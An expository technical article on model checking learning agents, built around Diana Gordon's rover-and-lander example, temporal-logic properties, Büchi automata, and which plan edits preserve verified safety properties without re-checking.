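# Model checking learned agents before and after they adapt

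## Automata, temporal properties and model checking

Model checking determines by exhaustive search whether a system meets a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a finite model, writes the requirement in a formal language and runs an algorithm that checks every behaviour the model allows. If the model fails the check, the algorithm usually returns a counterexample, which is a behaviour that breaks the requirement. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) describes a 1994 case in which a control system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes contained an error that would have worsened the shaking, and a model checker exposed it.

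A model checker's verdict applies to the model as it was when checked. This is little trouble for a circuit, which stays as built. But an agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses its own actions, may keep learning after deployment, and the model that passed the check then no longer describes it. Certifiers have the same difficulty. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argued that systems able to change their behaviour while running fit poorly with traditional standards such as DO-178B, which covers aviation software, because those standards rest on accumulated experience with earlier systems.

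Gordon, then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wanted agents that could learn in the field while obeying fixed constraints. Her title alludes to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human. That law is too broad to check, so the constraints have to be narrower, such as "Never delete a user's file".

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example is a mission to another planet, loosely modelled on Mars Pathfinder. A far rover, F, collects samples and data and hands them to an intermediary rover, I. Rover I carries them to the lander, L, which transmits data to Earth.

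Each machine's plan is an agent automaton, a finite set of states with transitions that depend on actions. Rover F is either COLLECTING or DELIVERING, rover I is either RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and the lander is TRANSMITTING, RECEIVING or PAUSING. Each state represents a subtask and limits what the agent may do. For example, rover I may only deliver when it is in DELIVERING, while the lander may transmit or pause when it is in TRANSMITTING.

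At each time step, all three machines act at once, observe what the others did and move to their next states. The rule for each move is a transition condition, a logical expression that can include the actions of several agents. The lander's whole plan fits in a small table, and under it the lander moves from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING when I-receive ∧ L-transmit is true (∧ means "and").

| Lander's state | Actions open to it | Next state if rover I receives | Next state if rover I delivers |
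|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | transmit, pause | RECEIVING after transmitting, PAUSING after pausing | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |
| PAUSING | pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |

The automaton is deterministic in the sense that the current state and all the agents' actions determine the next state. Gordon doesn't specify how an agent chooses among its permitted actions, which might depend on a sensor reading or a learned preference. This makes the verification result stronger, because a property that holds for the automaton holds whichever permitted actions the agents choose.

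These plans have no final state because the agents keep working indefinitely. The language of an automaton S, written ℒ(S), is therefore the set of all infinite action sequences that begin in an initial state and obey the transition conditions at every step.

Questions about the mission concern all three machines together, so the checker needs one automaton for the lot. This is the product automaton. Its states are triples, one state from each machine, and a joint transition exists wherever the three individual conditions can hold at the same time:

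M((f, i, l), (f′, i′, l′)) = M_F(f, f′) ∧ M_I(i, i′) ∧ M_L(l, l′)

Here M_F(f, f′) is the condition under which rover F moves from state f to state f′, and likewise for the other two. Suppose the machines start in (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING). If F delivers, I receives and L transmits, the product moves to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING).

### Two properties

Gordon puts two requirements on the joint plan. The first, P1, is that rover I never delivers while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would otherwise be taking in new data while sending old data to Earth. The second, P2, is that every delivery by rover F is eventually followed by the lander receiving.

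Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences in time, expresses both briefly. The symbol □ means "at every step", ◇ means "now or at some later step", ¬ means "not", and → means "implies".

P1 = □ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

P2 = □ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

P1 is an invariance property, which requires that something never happens. P2 is a response property, which requires that every trigger (here F-deliver) is eventually followed by a response (here L-receive). An automaton S satisfies a property P, written S ⊨ P, when every sequence in the language of S satisfies P.

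An observer could identify a breach of P1 at the step where it happens, but could never identify a breach of P2 at any step, because the lander might still receive on the next one. P2 also sets no deadline, so a lander satisfies it however long it waits before receiving. Gordon says her method does not handle response properties with time limits.

Researchers now apply the same notation to agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions and interprets the logic over that sequence. A response therefore has to arrive before the plan ends, which makes P2 more demanding than it is for a rover that never stops.

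### How the verdict lapses

Gordon's model checker found that the product of the three plans satisfies both P1 and P2. She says that most readers would struggle to see this from the diagrams, even though the three automata have only seven states in total.

P1 holds because the lander is ready to receive when rover I begins to deliver. Rover I can switch to DELIVERING at a step in which it receives from F while the lander transmits, and that same step moves the lander from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING.

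Suppose a learning step redirects one of the lander's transitions, so that when the lander transmits while rover I is receiving, it stays in TRANSMITTING instead of moving to RECEIVING. Gordon points out that the system can then reach the joint state (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING) in one step from the start, whereas the same actions previously forced the lander into RECEIVING. In the new state, rover I can only deliver and the lander is free to transmit, so P1 can fail on the next step, even though the change looks harmless when the lander is considered alone.

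P2 no longer holds either, even though neither rover's plan has changed. If the lander keeps transmitting, rover I stays in DELIVERING, rover F returns to collecting, and the lander never receives anything.

Many changes do not violate either property. For example, if the transmitter breaks and the lander deletes its transmit action, both properties still hold. Gordon proves that certain kinds of change preserve a property, so they require no new check, but the redirected transition is not one of them.

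### Searching for a bad cycle

Checking an invariance property requires only a simple search. The algorithm starts from each initial state, follows every transition and inspects every joint action along the way. If a joint action contains both I-deliver and L-transmit, P1 fails. The search must finish because it visits each state once and there are finitely many states.

P2 is harder to check because no single step violates it. The standard method, which goes back to Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper in the 1980s, also turns the property into an automaton, specifically a Büchi automaton, which has some states marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite sequence only if some run over that sequence passes through an accepting state infinitely often. *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) states that every formula of linear temporal logic has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the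 sequences satisfying the formula.

An automaton needs accepting states to express "eventually". *Almost Fair Simulations* (2026) gives a small example, an automaton over two events, a and b, that should require a to occur at some point. Without accepting states, it also admits the endless sequence b, b, b, and so on. Marking the right state as accepting excludes that sequence. A plain transition system can express only safety requirements, such as P1.

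The procedure then has three steps.

1. Build a Büchi automaton for the negated property, ¬P, so that it accepts exactly the violations. For P2, Gordon's version waits in state 1 until rover F delivers, moves to state 2, and remains there for as long as the lander fails to receive. State 2 is the accepting state. A run that stays in it forever corresponds to a delivery that nobody answers.
2. Form the product of the agent automaton with the automaton for ¬P. As *Simplifying LTL Model Checking Given Prior Knowledge* (2025) puts it formally, the language of such a product is the intersection of the two languages. Here the intersection contains the behaviours that the agents may show and that also break the property.
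3. Search the product for an accepting state that is reachable from an initial state and also reachable from itself.

In symbols, with ⊗ for the product and ∅ for the empty set:

S ⊨ P ⟺ ℒ(S) ⊆ ℒ(P) ⟺ ℒ(S) ∩ ℒ(¬P) = ∅ ⟺ ℒ(S ⊗ ¬P) = ∅

The search is for a lasso, a finite path leading into a cycle that contains an accepting state. A lasso is a counterexample because the agents could follow the path once and then repeat the cycle forever. Every step of that infinite behaviour obeys the agents' transition conditions, and every repetition of the cycle passes through the accepting state, so the behaviour belongs to both languages.

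Conversely, every violation implies a lasso. A violating run visits accepting states infinitely often, and there are only finitely many of them, so it must return to one. The stretch between two visits to the same state is a cycle. So if the search finds no lasso, there is no violation. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use this reduction to prove that model checking for such automata is decidable, meaning that an algorithm always terminates with the right answer.

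The altered lander gives a lasso short enough to write out. The last column is the state of the automaton for ¬P2.

| Joint state (F, I, L) | Joint action taken | State of ¬P2 |
|---|---|---|
| COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | F delivers, I receives, L transmits | 1 |
| DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING | F delivers, I delivers, L transmits | 2 |
| COLLECTING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING | F collects, I delivers, L transmits | 2 |

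The last action leads back to the state in the last row, so the cycle has length one. Rover F has delivered, and the lander transmits forever.

Gordon's program finds such cycles with a nested depth-first search. The outer search visits every reachable state of the product. Whenever it reaches an accepting state, a second search looks for a path from that state back to itself. The model checker Spin uses the same algorithm. According to *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the user of Spin describes the system in the modelling language Promela and states the property. Spin negates the property, builds the Büchi automaton, explores the product and, if it finds a violation, prints the trace that violates the property.

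Robot planners use the same search to find a run that satisfies the specification instead of one that violates it. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the Büchi automaton represents the task itself rather than its negation, so a lasso is a plan the robot can carry out.

Exhaustive search of this kind is sound, meaning it never reports success when the property is violated, and complete, meaning it never reports a violation when the property holds. Faster checks are often sound but not complete.

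Gordon's automaton for P2 checks only whether the first delivery in each sequence gets a response. Her data structures required deterministic automata, and no deterministic Büchi automaton with finitely many states can express the negation of a full response property. The two versions of the property were equivalent in her experiments, but in general a plan could respond to the first delivery but not to a later one. A nondeterministic automaton avoids the restriction by branching at every delivery, with one branch for the case in which that delivery gets no response.

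### The size of the product

The mission's product has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Taking the product with a property automaton multiplies this by the number of states in the automaton, which is usually small. Adding agents increases the total more, because each one multiplies it by its own number of states. With k states each, n agents have kⁿ joint states, so the total grows exponentially with the number of agents.

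In Gordon's larger timing experiments, three agents with 45 states each had 91,125 joint states. With 12 joint actions, the transition table had more than a million entries. Ten such agents would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ joint states. Some of these may be unreachable, but in the worst case all of them can be reached.

Verification researchers have found ways to avoid listing states one by one, and Gordon cites a system of 10¹²⁰ states that a team had checked by 1994. She also notes that many of these techniques apply only to restricted kinds of system and that none was designed for checking again after learning. In a later interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, Gordon (by then Diana Spears) said she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems, for computational reasons. She said she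 had come to lean towards checking systems while they run.

### Probabilities

P1 and P2 are all-or-nothing requirements, which suit a world where the designer can rule out bad outcomes. Where a wheel may jam or a sensor may misread, it is often useful to know how likely a bad outcome is, and Gordon's automata cannot express that probability.

A Markov chain can. It is a finite set of states with a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′, where the probabilities out of each state sum to one and the next state depends only on the present one. A typical probabilistic property is "the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.01". To check it, let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. Then x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state, and otherwise

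x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

with the sum running over all next states s′. This is a system of linear equations, and the property holds if the solution at the initial state is no more than 0.01.

For example, suppose a rover must make ten trips and has a 0.001 chance of getting permanently stuck on each. The probability that it gets stuck at some point is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996, so the property narrowly holds. If dust raises the chance per trip to 0.002, the total rises to about 0.0198 and the property fails.

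A Markov decision process adds choice. In each state the agent may have several actions, and the probabilities P(s, a, s′) depend on the action a as well as the state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses, and in current systems it is often a neural network. Once the policy is fixed and depends only on the present state, the choices disappear and a Markov chain remains. If the policy is unknown or still changing, the checker can compute the worst case over all policies by taking the least favourable action in every state:

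x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

Suppose the rover has a slow route with a 0.001 chance of getting stuck and a fast route with a 0.002 chance. A policy that always takes the slow route satisfies the bound, but one that takes the fast route on even one of the ten trips has a total risk of about 0.0109 and violates it. So a correct verdict on one policy can give little information about the policy that a small amount of further learning produces.

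### Three kinds of change

The automaton A represents the agent, and the automaton E represents its environment. If the model checker returns yes, then ℒ(A ⊗ E) ⊆ ℒ(P). Changing A, E or P can make this inclusion false.

Learning changes A. The lander's redirected transition is one example. Another is further training of a neural network, though there is no automaton to compare until someone extracts one from the network.

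The environment can change while the agent stays the same, for example when dust doubles the rover's chance of getting stuck. The modeller decides what counts as agent and what counts as environment. In a model of the lander, the two rovers are part of the environment, so the environment changes when rover I learns something new.

The property changes when people change what they require of the agents. For example, mission control might require the lander to receive within ten steps of a delivery. The agents behave as before, but the earlier result for P2 does not determine whether the new property holds. Relaxing a property that already holds requires no new check, because a language contained in ℒ(P) is also contained in any larger set. Tightening a property requires a new check, but the product of the agents can be reused.

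Gordon uses a 1991 failure in New York to illustrate how one party's adaptation can change the conditions for everyone else. Local electric utilities were overloaded, and by her account AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. A power overload followed, and AT&T lost its own supply. Its regional network broke down, and the failure spread nationally and disrupted air traffic control. People made that adaptation by hand, but Gordon expected software agents to make more and more such adaptations.

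Model checking cannot detect another kind of mismatch, in which the machines do something the automaton does not allow. When that happens, the verdict on the automaton no longer carries over to the machines. The rover example assumes that each agent sees the relevant actions of the others at every step. A lost radio message could leave the real lander in a state that the product automaton rules out, and rerunning the model checker on the same automaton would still report that the property holds.

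### Verify, deploy, adapt, re-verify, repair

Gordon arranges all this in a cycle. Before deployment, a human designer writes the plans, or an evolutionary algorithm produces them in simulation by repeatedly varying candidate plans and keeping the better ones. A model checker verifies the result, and the designers repair whatever fails. The agents are then deployed. When conditions require it, an agent adapts its plan by one learning step, and the changed plan is re-verified, meaning that the properties are checked on it again. If the check succeeds, the agents continue with the new plan. If it fails, the counterexample guides the choice of a different learning step or a repair, and the cycle continues for as long as the mission lasts.

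If all the agents follow one joint plan, Gordon assigns the checking to the agent with the most computing power, in this case the lander, which adapts the plan, re-verifies it and sends out copies. If each agent keeps its own plan, the agents take turns to learn and send their plans to the lander, which must rebuild the product of those plans before it can check anything. Both arrangements assume that the environment changes slowly enough for the agents to keep up by making one small change at a time.

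The first verification can take as long as the designers are willing to wait. Gordon set out to make re-verification fast, because it happens in the field after every learning step, possibly while the rovers are waiting for the answer. She left the repair of a failed plan to future work.

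## Changes to an agent that preserve a property without re-checking

Some edits to a plan can never make it violate a property it already satisfies. An agent that makes only such edits does not need to re-verify the property, however large its automaton is. Gordon introduced the idea of learning steps with this guarantee in *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998), and in her 2000 paper she identified which edits have it.

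### The edits

Gordon treats learning as a series of small changes to transition conditions. As before, M(v, w) is the condition for moving from state v to state w, and it amounts to a set of joint actions. If there is no edge, or transition, from v to w, M(v, w) is 0, which no action satisfies. The table lists the four primitive edits, where z stands for one or more actions.

| Edit | Condition before | Condition after |
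|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge | M(v, w) | 0 |
| Narrow a condition | M(v, w) | M(v, w) ∧ ¬z, with some actions left |
| Add an edge | 0 | z |
| Widen a condition | M(v, w), which is not 0 | M(v, w) ∨ z |

One change to an agent may involve several of these operations. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander deletes the transmit action from its TRANSMITTING state. This deletes the edge to RECEIVING, which the lander could follow only by transmitting. It also narrows the edge from TRANSMITTING back to itself, which the lander can still follow by pausing while rover I delivers.

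Two-step edits move actions from one edge to another. The learner removes the actions z from M(v, w) and adds them to M(v, u), so the agent has the same actions available in state v, but some of them now lead to u instead of w. The edge from v to u may already exist or be new. In a special case that Gordon calls "stay", the actions move to the edge from v back to v, so the agent stays in v when it takes them. She considers this a natural adaptation. For instance, if rover I gets stuck at the lander, it can replace its transition back to RECEIVING with one that always keeps it in DELIVERING.

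Gordon leaves out edits that add or delete states. Her properties concern actions, so a new state does not affect them until edges connect it to the rest of the plan.

### Deleting and narrowing

Gordon proves that deleting an edge between a trigger and its response does not stop the agent from reaching the response, while acknowledging that it might seem to. Let S be the automaton before the edit and S′ the automaton after it.

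1. Deleting an edge or narrowing its condition only removes actions from that condition. So any action that satisfies M′(v, w) in the new automaton also satisfies M(v, w) in the old one.
2. Take any sequence of actions x₀, x₁, x₂, … in ℒ(S′). By definition, S′ has a matching run v₀, v₁, v₂, … that starts in an initial state, and each xᵢ satisfies M′(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁).
3. By step 1, each xᵢ also satisfies M(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁). The same run therefore exists in S, and the sequence belongs to ℒ(S).
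4. Hence ℒ(S′) ⊆ ℒ(S). If S ⊨ P, then ℒ(S) ⊆ ℒ(P), so ℒ(S′) ⊆ ℒ(P), which means that S′ ⊨ P.

Deleting the edge between a trigger and its response removes every sequence that used that edge. The remaining sequences were all in the original language, where every trigger had a response.

The proof assumes only that P is a requirement on every sequence, so it covers invariance properties, response properties and any other property in linear temporal logic. It also doesn't depend on the size of S.

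Adding an edge or widening a condition gives ℒ(S) ⊆ ℒ(S′), and the earlier verdict does not cover any new sequences. An invariance property fails if the agent can reach the start of a new edge that permits an action the property forbids.

### Edits that preserve every invariance property

An invariance property forbids certain actions wherever they occur, so whether an agent satisfies it depends on which actions are reachable, not on their order. An action is reachable if some path from an initial state leads to an edge that permits it. Gordon proves that a kind of edit is guaranteed to preserve all invariance properties exactly when it can never make a new action or a new state reachable.

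In one direction, if nothing new becomes reachable, every action in a sequence of S′ was already reachable in S. None of those actions is forbidden, because the property held for S.

For the other direction, suppose an edit makes some action a reachable for the first time. The property □¬a held before the edit and fails after it. A particular edit may make a new state reachable and still preserve every invariance property, if all the actions in that state already occur elsewhere. But the theorem concerns kinds of edit, and a kind that can make new states reachable can add one where a forbidden action is available.

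Two kinds of edit pass this test even though they can enlarge the language. The first moves actions onto an existing edge. It passes because the agent could already take those actions in the same state and could already reach the state at the end of the edge. The second, a stay edit, passes because it leads back to the state the agent is in. Moving actions onto a new edge fails the test, since the edge may lead to a state the agent could not reach before.

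Widening the condition on an edge can also break a property, but its effects are more limited. It can make new actions reachable but not new states, because the edge already existed. Gordon uses this limit to design very fast checks for this change.

The result matters in practice because, as Gordon notes, many important applications need only invariance properties. In those applications, an agent can reroute its existing actions along existing edges any number of times without re-checking.

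### New loops and response properties

Response properties depend on order, and Gordon's counterexample shows how a stay edit can break one. The property is that every a is eventually followed by d:

P3 = □ (a → ◇ d)

In her automaton, action b brings the agent to state 2, where it can repeat action e or take action a and move to state 3. The automaton satisfies P3, so any sequence that enters state 3 must later include d.

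Now the learner deletes the edge from state 2 to state 3 and makes action a lead back to state 2. The agent can then perform b and repeat a forever without performing d. No new action has become reachable, and every invariance property still holds, but P3 fails.

Gordon proved that a kind of edit is not guaranteed to preserve response properties if it can add a sequence that ends by repeating the same stretch forever. In such a sequence, a trigger may occur before the repetition starts and never be followed by a response. In a finite automaton, any edit that adds sequences adds at least one that ends this way, so among Gordon's edits, only deleting and narrowing are safe for response properties.

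An edit without a guarantee may still preserve the property. In this example, if the learner had moved an action other than *a* onto the loop, repeating that action would have left no trigger unanswered. A guarantee covers a whole kind of edit in advance. For other edits, only checking the particular plan can show whether the property still holds.

### When one agent of a group learns

The results so far concern edits to the automaton that the model checker verified. They still apply if a team follows one joint plan and edits that plan directly. If each agent has its own plan, an edit changes one agent's automaton, but the property concerns the product of all the agents' automata, so several of the guarantees no longer hold.

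The product has an edge only where the agents' conditions share a joint action. In Gordon's example, one automaton has an edge from state 1 to state 2 with condition d, and a second has an edge from state 1′ back to itself that permits b but not d. These conditions share no joint action, so the product has no edge from (1, 1′) to (2, 1′). If the first agent widens its condition to d ∨ b, the product gains that edge, with condition b. The group can now reach a joint state that may have been unreachable before, even though the first agent only widened an existing edge.

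Redirecting the lander's transition broke P1 in the same way. This was a stay edit, so it made nothing new reachable in the lander's own automaton, but in the product it added an edge to a joint state that the group could not reach before.

Deleting and narrowing keep their guarantees because the language of the product is the intersection of the agents' languages, and shrinking one agent's language cannot enlarge that intersection. The agents don't need to rebuild the product. Gordon's results for all the edits follow, where "may fail" means the property needs a new check.

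| Edit | Invariance, one automaton | Response, one automaton | Invariance, one agent of a group | Response, one agent of a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge or an action | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Narrow a condition | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Move actions to an existing edge | preserved | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Stay | preserved | may fail | may fail | may fail |
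| Move actions to a new edge | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Add an edge or an action | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Widen a condition | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

When the agents in a group learn separately, the only safe changes are those that remove options. This severely restricts learning, because an agent in an unforeseen situation will often need to do something its old plan did not allow.

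It can also be hard to tell whether a change only removes options, because an edge that seems to have been deleted has really been moved if the agent still performs the same action. When the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander only loses an action. When the lander redirects its transition, it loses an edge, but it still transmits in the same circumstances and has to end up in some state afterwards.

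Rule-based controllers pose a similar problem. The theorem applies to deletions from the automaton, but deleting a rule may add edges to the automaton that the rules describe. A smoothing rule, for example, restrains behaviour, so removing it permits more. When Garrone (2026) removed one from a simulated inventory controller in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, the controller's orders became too volatile.

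### Dead ends and empty languages

An automaton with an empty language satisfies every property, because there is no sequence to violate it. Repeated deletion can produce one.

If the lander loses its transmit and pause actions and can only receive, it has no action available in TRANSMITTING or PAUSING. If it starts in RECEIVING, rover I is receiving too, and the lander's first action takes it to TRANSMITTING, where it is stuck. The product now has no infinite sequences, so P1 and P2 both hold, as does the absurd requirement that the lander transmit at every step.

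Gordon was aware of this. She wrote that the learner must check that the language is not empty, and that she was developing efficient methods for doing so. That check is necessary, but it doesn't catch every dead end.

Suppose we delete every edge out of state 3 in the automaton from the P3 example, as it was before the stay edit. The language still contains b followed by e forever, so it is not empty. It contains no sequence with an a, because a leads to state 3 and no infinite sequence can continue from there. P3 therefore holds. But an agent following this plan can still take a in state 2, reach state 3 and stop without ever performing d. The proof is correct for infinite sequences, but it does not cover this finite run.

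Invariance properties do not have this weakness, provided the original automaton had no dead ends. Any finite path in the edited automaton was also a path in the original, where it could continue forever, so every action on it was part of a sequence that the checker had already verified.

A modeller can make dead ends visible by giving each one an edge back to itself, labelled with an action such as "idle". In the example, this adds the sequence b, a, idle, idle, and so on, which violates P3 as it should. But the edit then adds behaviour as well as removing it, so the guarantee for deletion no longer applies. The guarantee is safe to use for response properties only if every reachable state still has an action the agent can take, whatever the other agents do.

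### Properties that hold vacuously

An agent can also satisfy a property by never getting into the situation the property is about. For example, a lander that never transmits satisfies P1, because it can't transmit while rover I delivers, but it also can't send data to Earth.

Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a system that must acknowledge every request and passes because it never receives one. The paper cites experience at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The IBM researchers reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

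A property is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with anything else would leave the verdict unchanged. When the part occurs only once, as in P1 and P2, one extra run of the model checker settles the matter. The user replaces the part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy, and checks the result. For P2, replacing "◇ L-receive" with "false" gives

□ ¬F-deliver

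If this also holds, rover F never delivers, and P2 holds whether or not the lander ever receives. For P1, replacing "I-deliver" with "true" gives □ ¬L-transmit, which holds once the lander deletes its transmit action. Both tests are invariance checks, which need only a simple search.

In her timing experiments, Gordon built the starting plans for response properties so that no trigger could occur, which made all of those properties hold vacuously before learning. The experiments therefore tested whether an edit introduced a trigger with no response, rather than whether existing triggers kept their responses.

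Gordon's framework separates usefulness from safety. The evolutionary algorithm uses a fitness function to score how well each plan serves the agent's goals. The guarantee for deletion covers only the checked properties, so a designer who relies on it still needs a similar measure to notice if the lander has stopped doing its job.

### Properties about what remains possible

Mission control cannot prevent the loss of transmission by adding a linear temporal logic property to the list. By the proof above, any such property that holds for every sequence of the original plan also holds for every sequence of the reduced plan. Linear temporal logic only describes what happens along each sequence, so it cannot require that the lander still be able to transmit.

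Branching-time logics, such as CTL (computation tree logic), can describe possibilities. CTL puts A ("on every continuation") or E ("on some continuation") before each temporal operator. G means "always" and F means "at some point", like □ and ◇. The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) list "EF request" as a sanity check, which means that a request can occur at some point. They also give "AG EF reset", which requires that a reset state be reachable from every state the system can reach.

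The corresponding requirements for the lander are that it can transmit at some point (EF L-transmit) and that it can always get back to transmitting (AG EF L-transmit). Deleting the transmit action makes both false. Gordon's claim that deletion preserves any property expressible in temporal logic is still correct, because she assumes linear temporal logic throughout.

Properties that require only some suitable continuation behave in the opposite way to P1 and P2. Adding an edge preserves EF L-transmit because the old path to a transmission still exists, but deleting an edge may remove the only such path.

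AG EF L-transmit combines both forms, and either adding or deleting edges can break it. A deletion can remove the lander's path back to transmitting, and an addition can lead it into a state with no such path. The same applies to other requirements that an option stay open, such as being able to return to base or to shut down. An agent that makes only edits that are safe for other properties could still lose these options, so they need a separate check even after a deletion.

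### Simulation

One way to justify a change is language inclusion, which compares complete sequences. Another is simulation, which compares two automata step by step and also works for changes that are not simple edits.

An automaton S simulates an automaton S′ if there is a way to pair their states such that:

- each initial state of S′ has a partner among the initial states of S;
- paired states have the same labels, meaning that the same basic facts are true in both;
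- whenever S′ can move from a state, S can make a matching move from that state's partner, and the two new states are also paired.

This follows the definition in Gurfinkel and Chechik, who attach labels to states. The labels in Gordon's automata are on the transitions, so a matching move must have the same action.

If S simulates S′, S can match everything S′ does. After a deletion, pairing each state with itself gives a simulation, because every move left in S′ was already in S. The argument also works if S′ is a completely rewritten plan with different states, as long as some suitable pairing exists.

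Simulation preserves every property in the logic ACTL\*, so if S satisfies such a property, S′ does too. ACTL\* is the part of the logic CTL\* that allows A but not E, and allows negation only in front of basic facts. It covers all of linear temporal logic and some properties that linear temporal logic can't express.

Language inclusion is not enough for these extra properties. Suppose one machine performs a and can then perform either b or c before starting again. A second machine, on performing a, moves either to a state that allows only b or to one that allows only c. Both machines have the same language, but only the second satisfies the requirement that, after every a, the next action is certain to be b or certain to be c. The second machine does not simulate the first, because neither of its two states after a can match both b and c.

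The committed machine is nondeterministic because a can lead to two different states. For deterministic automata with one initial state and no dead ends, simulation and language inclusion coincide.

The preservation theorem for ACTL\*, like Gordon's proof for deletion, needs care with dead ends, which are states without a successor. Gurfinkel and Chechik assume that every state has a successor. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) applies simulation to Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes, and first converts their state graphs because they can contain deadlocks.

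Bisimulation is a stronger relation, in which a single pairing lets each automaton match every move of the other. Gurfinkel and Chechik state that it preserves the whole of CTL\*, including properties such as AG EF L-transmit. But bisimilar automata have equivalent behaviour, so an agent could merge two duplicate states and remain bisimilar to its earlier version, but it couldn't learn to do anything new or give up anything it used to do.

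Simulation equivalence is an intermediate relation in which each automaton simulates the other, but the two simulations may pair states differently. *An efficient simulation algorithm based on abstract interpretation* (2007) describes how to merge a model's equivalent states to get a smaller model that satisfies exactly the same ACTL\* properties.

Someone still has to find a mapping from the new automaton to the old one. Gordon describes a 1994 method by Sekar, Lin and Ramakrishnan, for software that changes, that generates possible mappings and tests each in turn. If a mapping passes, a theorem guarantees that the change is safe. This approach seemed to her to require a lot of computation. Her own results avoid the search because the learner's edit is already known.

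Simulation also recovers some of the guarantees that groups lose. Every move of a product is a move of each agent in it, so each agent's automaton simulates the product. Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, based a method on this relation. It uses a subset of CTL in which any property of a component also holds for the system that contains it. If an invariance property holds for one agent's automaton alone, a stay edit to that automaton preserves the property, so it still holds for the whole group whatever the other agents do.

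P1 does not qualify because the lander's own automaton allows it to transmit while rover I delivers. P1 holds only because the three plans together never reach that situation. Designers who want agents to learn separately therefore have a reason to choose constraints that each agent can satisfy by itself.

### Later work on robot teams

Gordon later studied teams whose members may drop out. Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis (2004) modelled a team of robots as a discrete-event system, which moves between states when events occur. A supervisor, itself an automaton, restricts events to keep the team's behaviour within limits.

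They distinguished controllable events, which the supervisor can prevent, from uncontrollable ones, such as a robot going offline. This limits what can be deleted. Disabling a controllable event removes edges and preserves every property required of all sequences, but deleting an uncontrollable event from the model would not stop it from happening. Similarly, the lander can give up its own actions but can't delete the transitions it needs to respond to rover I.

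When a robot drops out, its teammates may also face a situation that the original product did not include, so the earlier verification result may not apply to the remaining team. Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis addressed this by letting the supervisor's structure adapt to uncontrollable events, and combined learning with verification to restore assurance about the team's behaviour.

In the interview with MIRI, Spears said that researchers at NASA Ames built on her ideas using control theory properties, such as stability, instead of temporal logic. A group at the University of Southern California also built on her work, applying safety constraints to teams of humans and artificial agents whose plans were based on Markov decision processes in which the agents cannot fully observe the state.

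## Re-checking only the part of the automaton that changed

When agents in a group learn separately, any edit that does more than remove options calls for a new check. A full check would mostly repeat the previous one, because most of the automaton is unchanged. Gordon wrote several algorithms that avoid this repetition. They all assume that the property held just before the edit, so any violation must involve something the edit introduced.

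### Patching the product

Gordon stores each plan as a table, with a row for every state and a column for every joint action. Each entry gives the next state, or 0 if the agent has no transition for that action. The product's table has the same form, with joint states as rows. Her algorithms treat a learning step as a change to one entry in one table.

For three agents with 45 states each and 12 joint actions, the product table has 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. Suppose one agent changes so that a single action, taken in a single state, now leads to a different state. This can affect only the product entries whose row contains that state and whose column is that action. The other two agents can be in any of 45 × 45 combinations of states, so 2,025 entries, or one in 540, can change. The program recomputes only those.

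The lander's redirected transition is a small example of this. It covers two joint actions, because rover F may be collecting or delivering while rover I receives and the lander transmits. The mission's product table has 12 × 12 = 144 entries, and the edit involves eight of them. Five stay at 0 because one of the rovers cannot take the action in that state. The other three change as follows.

| Joint state (F, I, L) | Rover F's action | Next state before the edit | Next state after the edit |
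|---|---|---|---|
| COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | collect | DELIVERING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING | DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING |
| COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | deliver | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING |
| DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | deliver | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING |

### Restarting the search

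An edit has no effect until the agents take the changed transition, so the new search can start there instead of at the initial states. Gordon's procedure has three steps.

1. Take the joint states that contain the changed state and that the earlier search visited. These are the new starting points. The program knows which they are because the earlier search left a mark on every state it visited.
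2. From each starting point, follow only the changed action. The other actions lead where they led before.
3. After that first step, explore in every direction, as a full search would.

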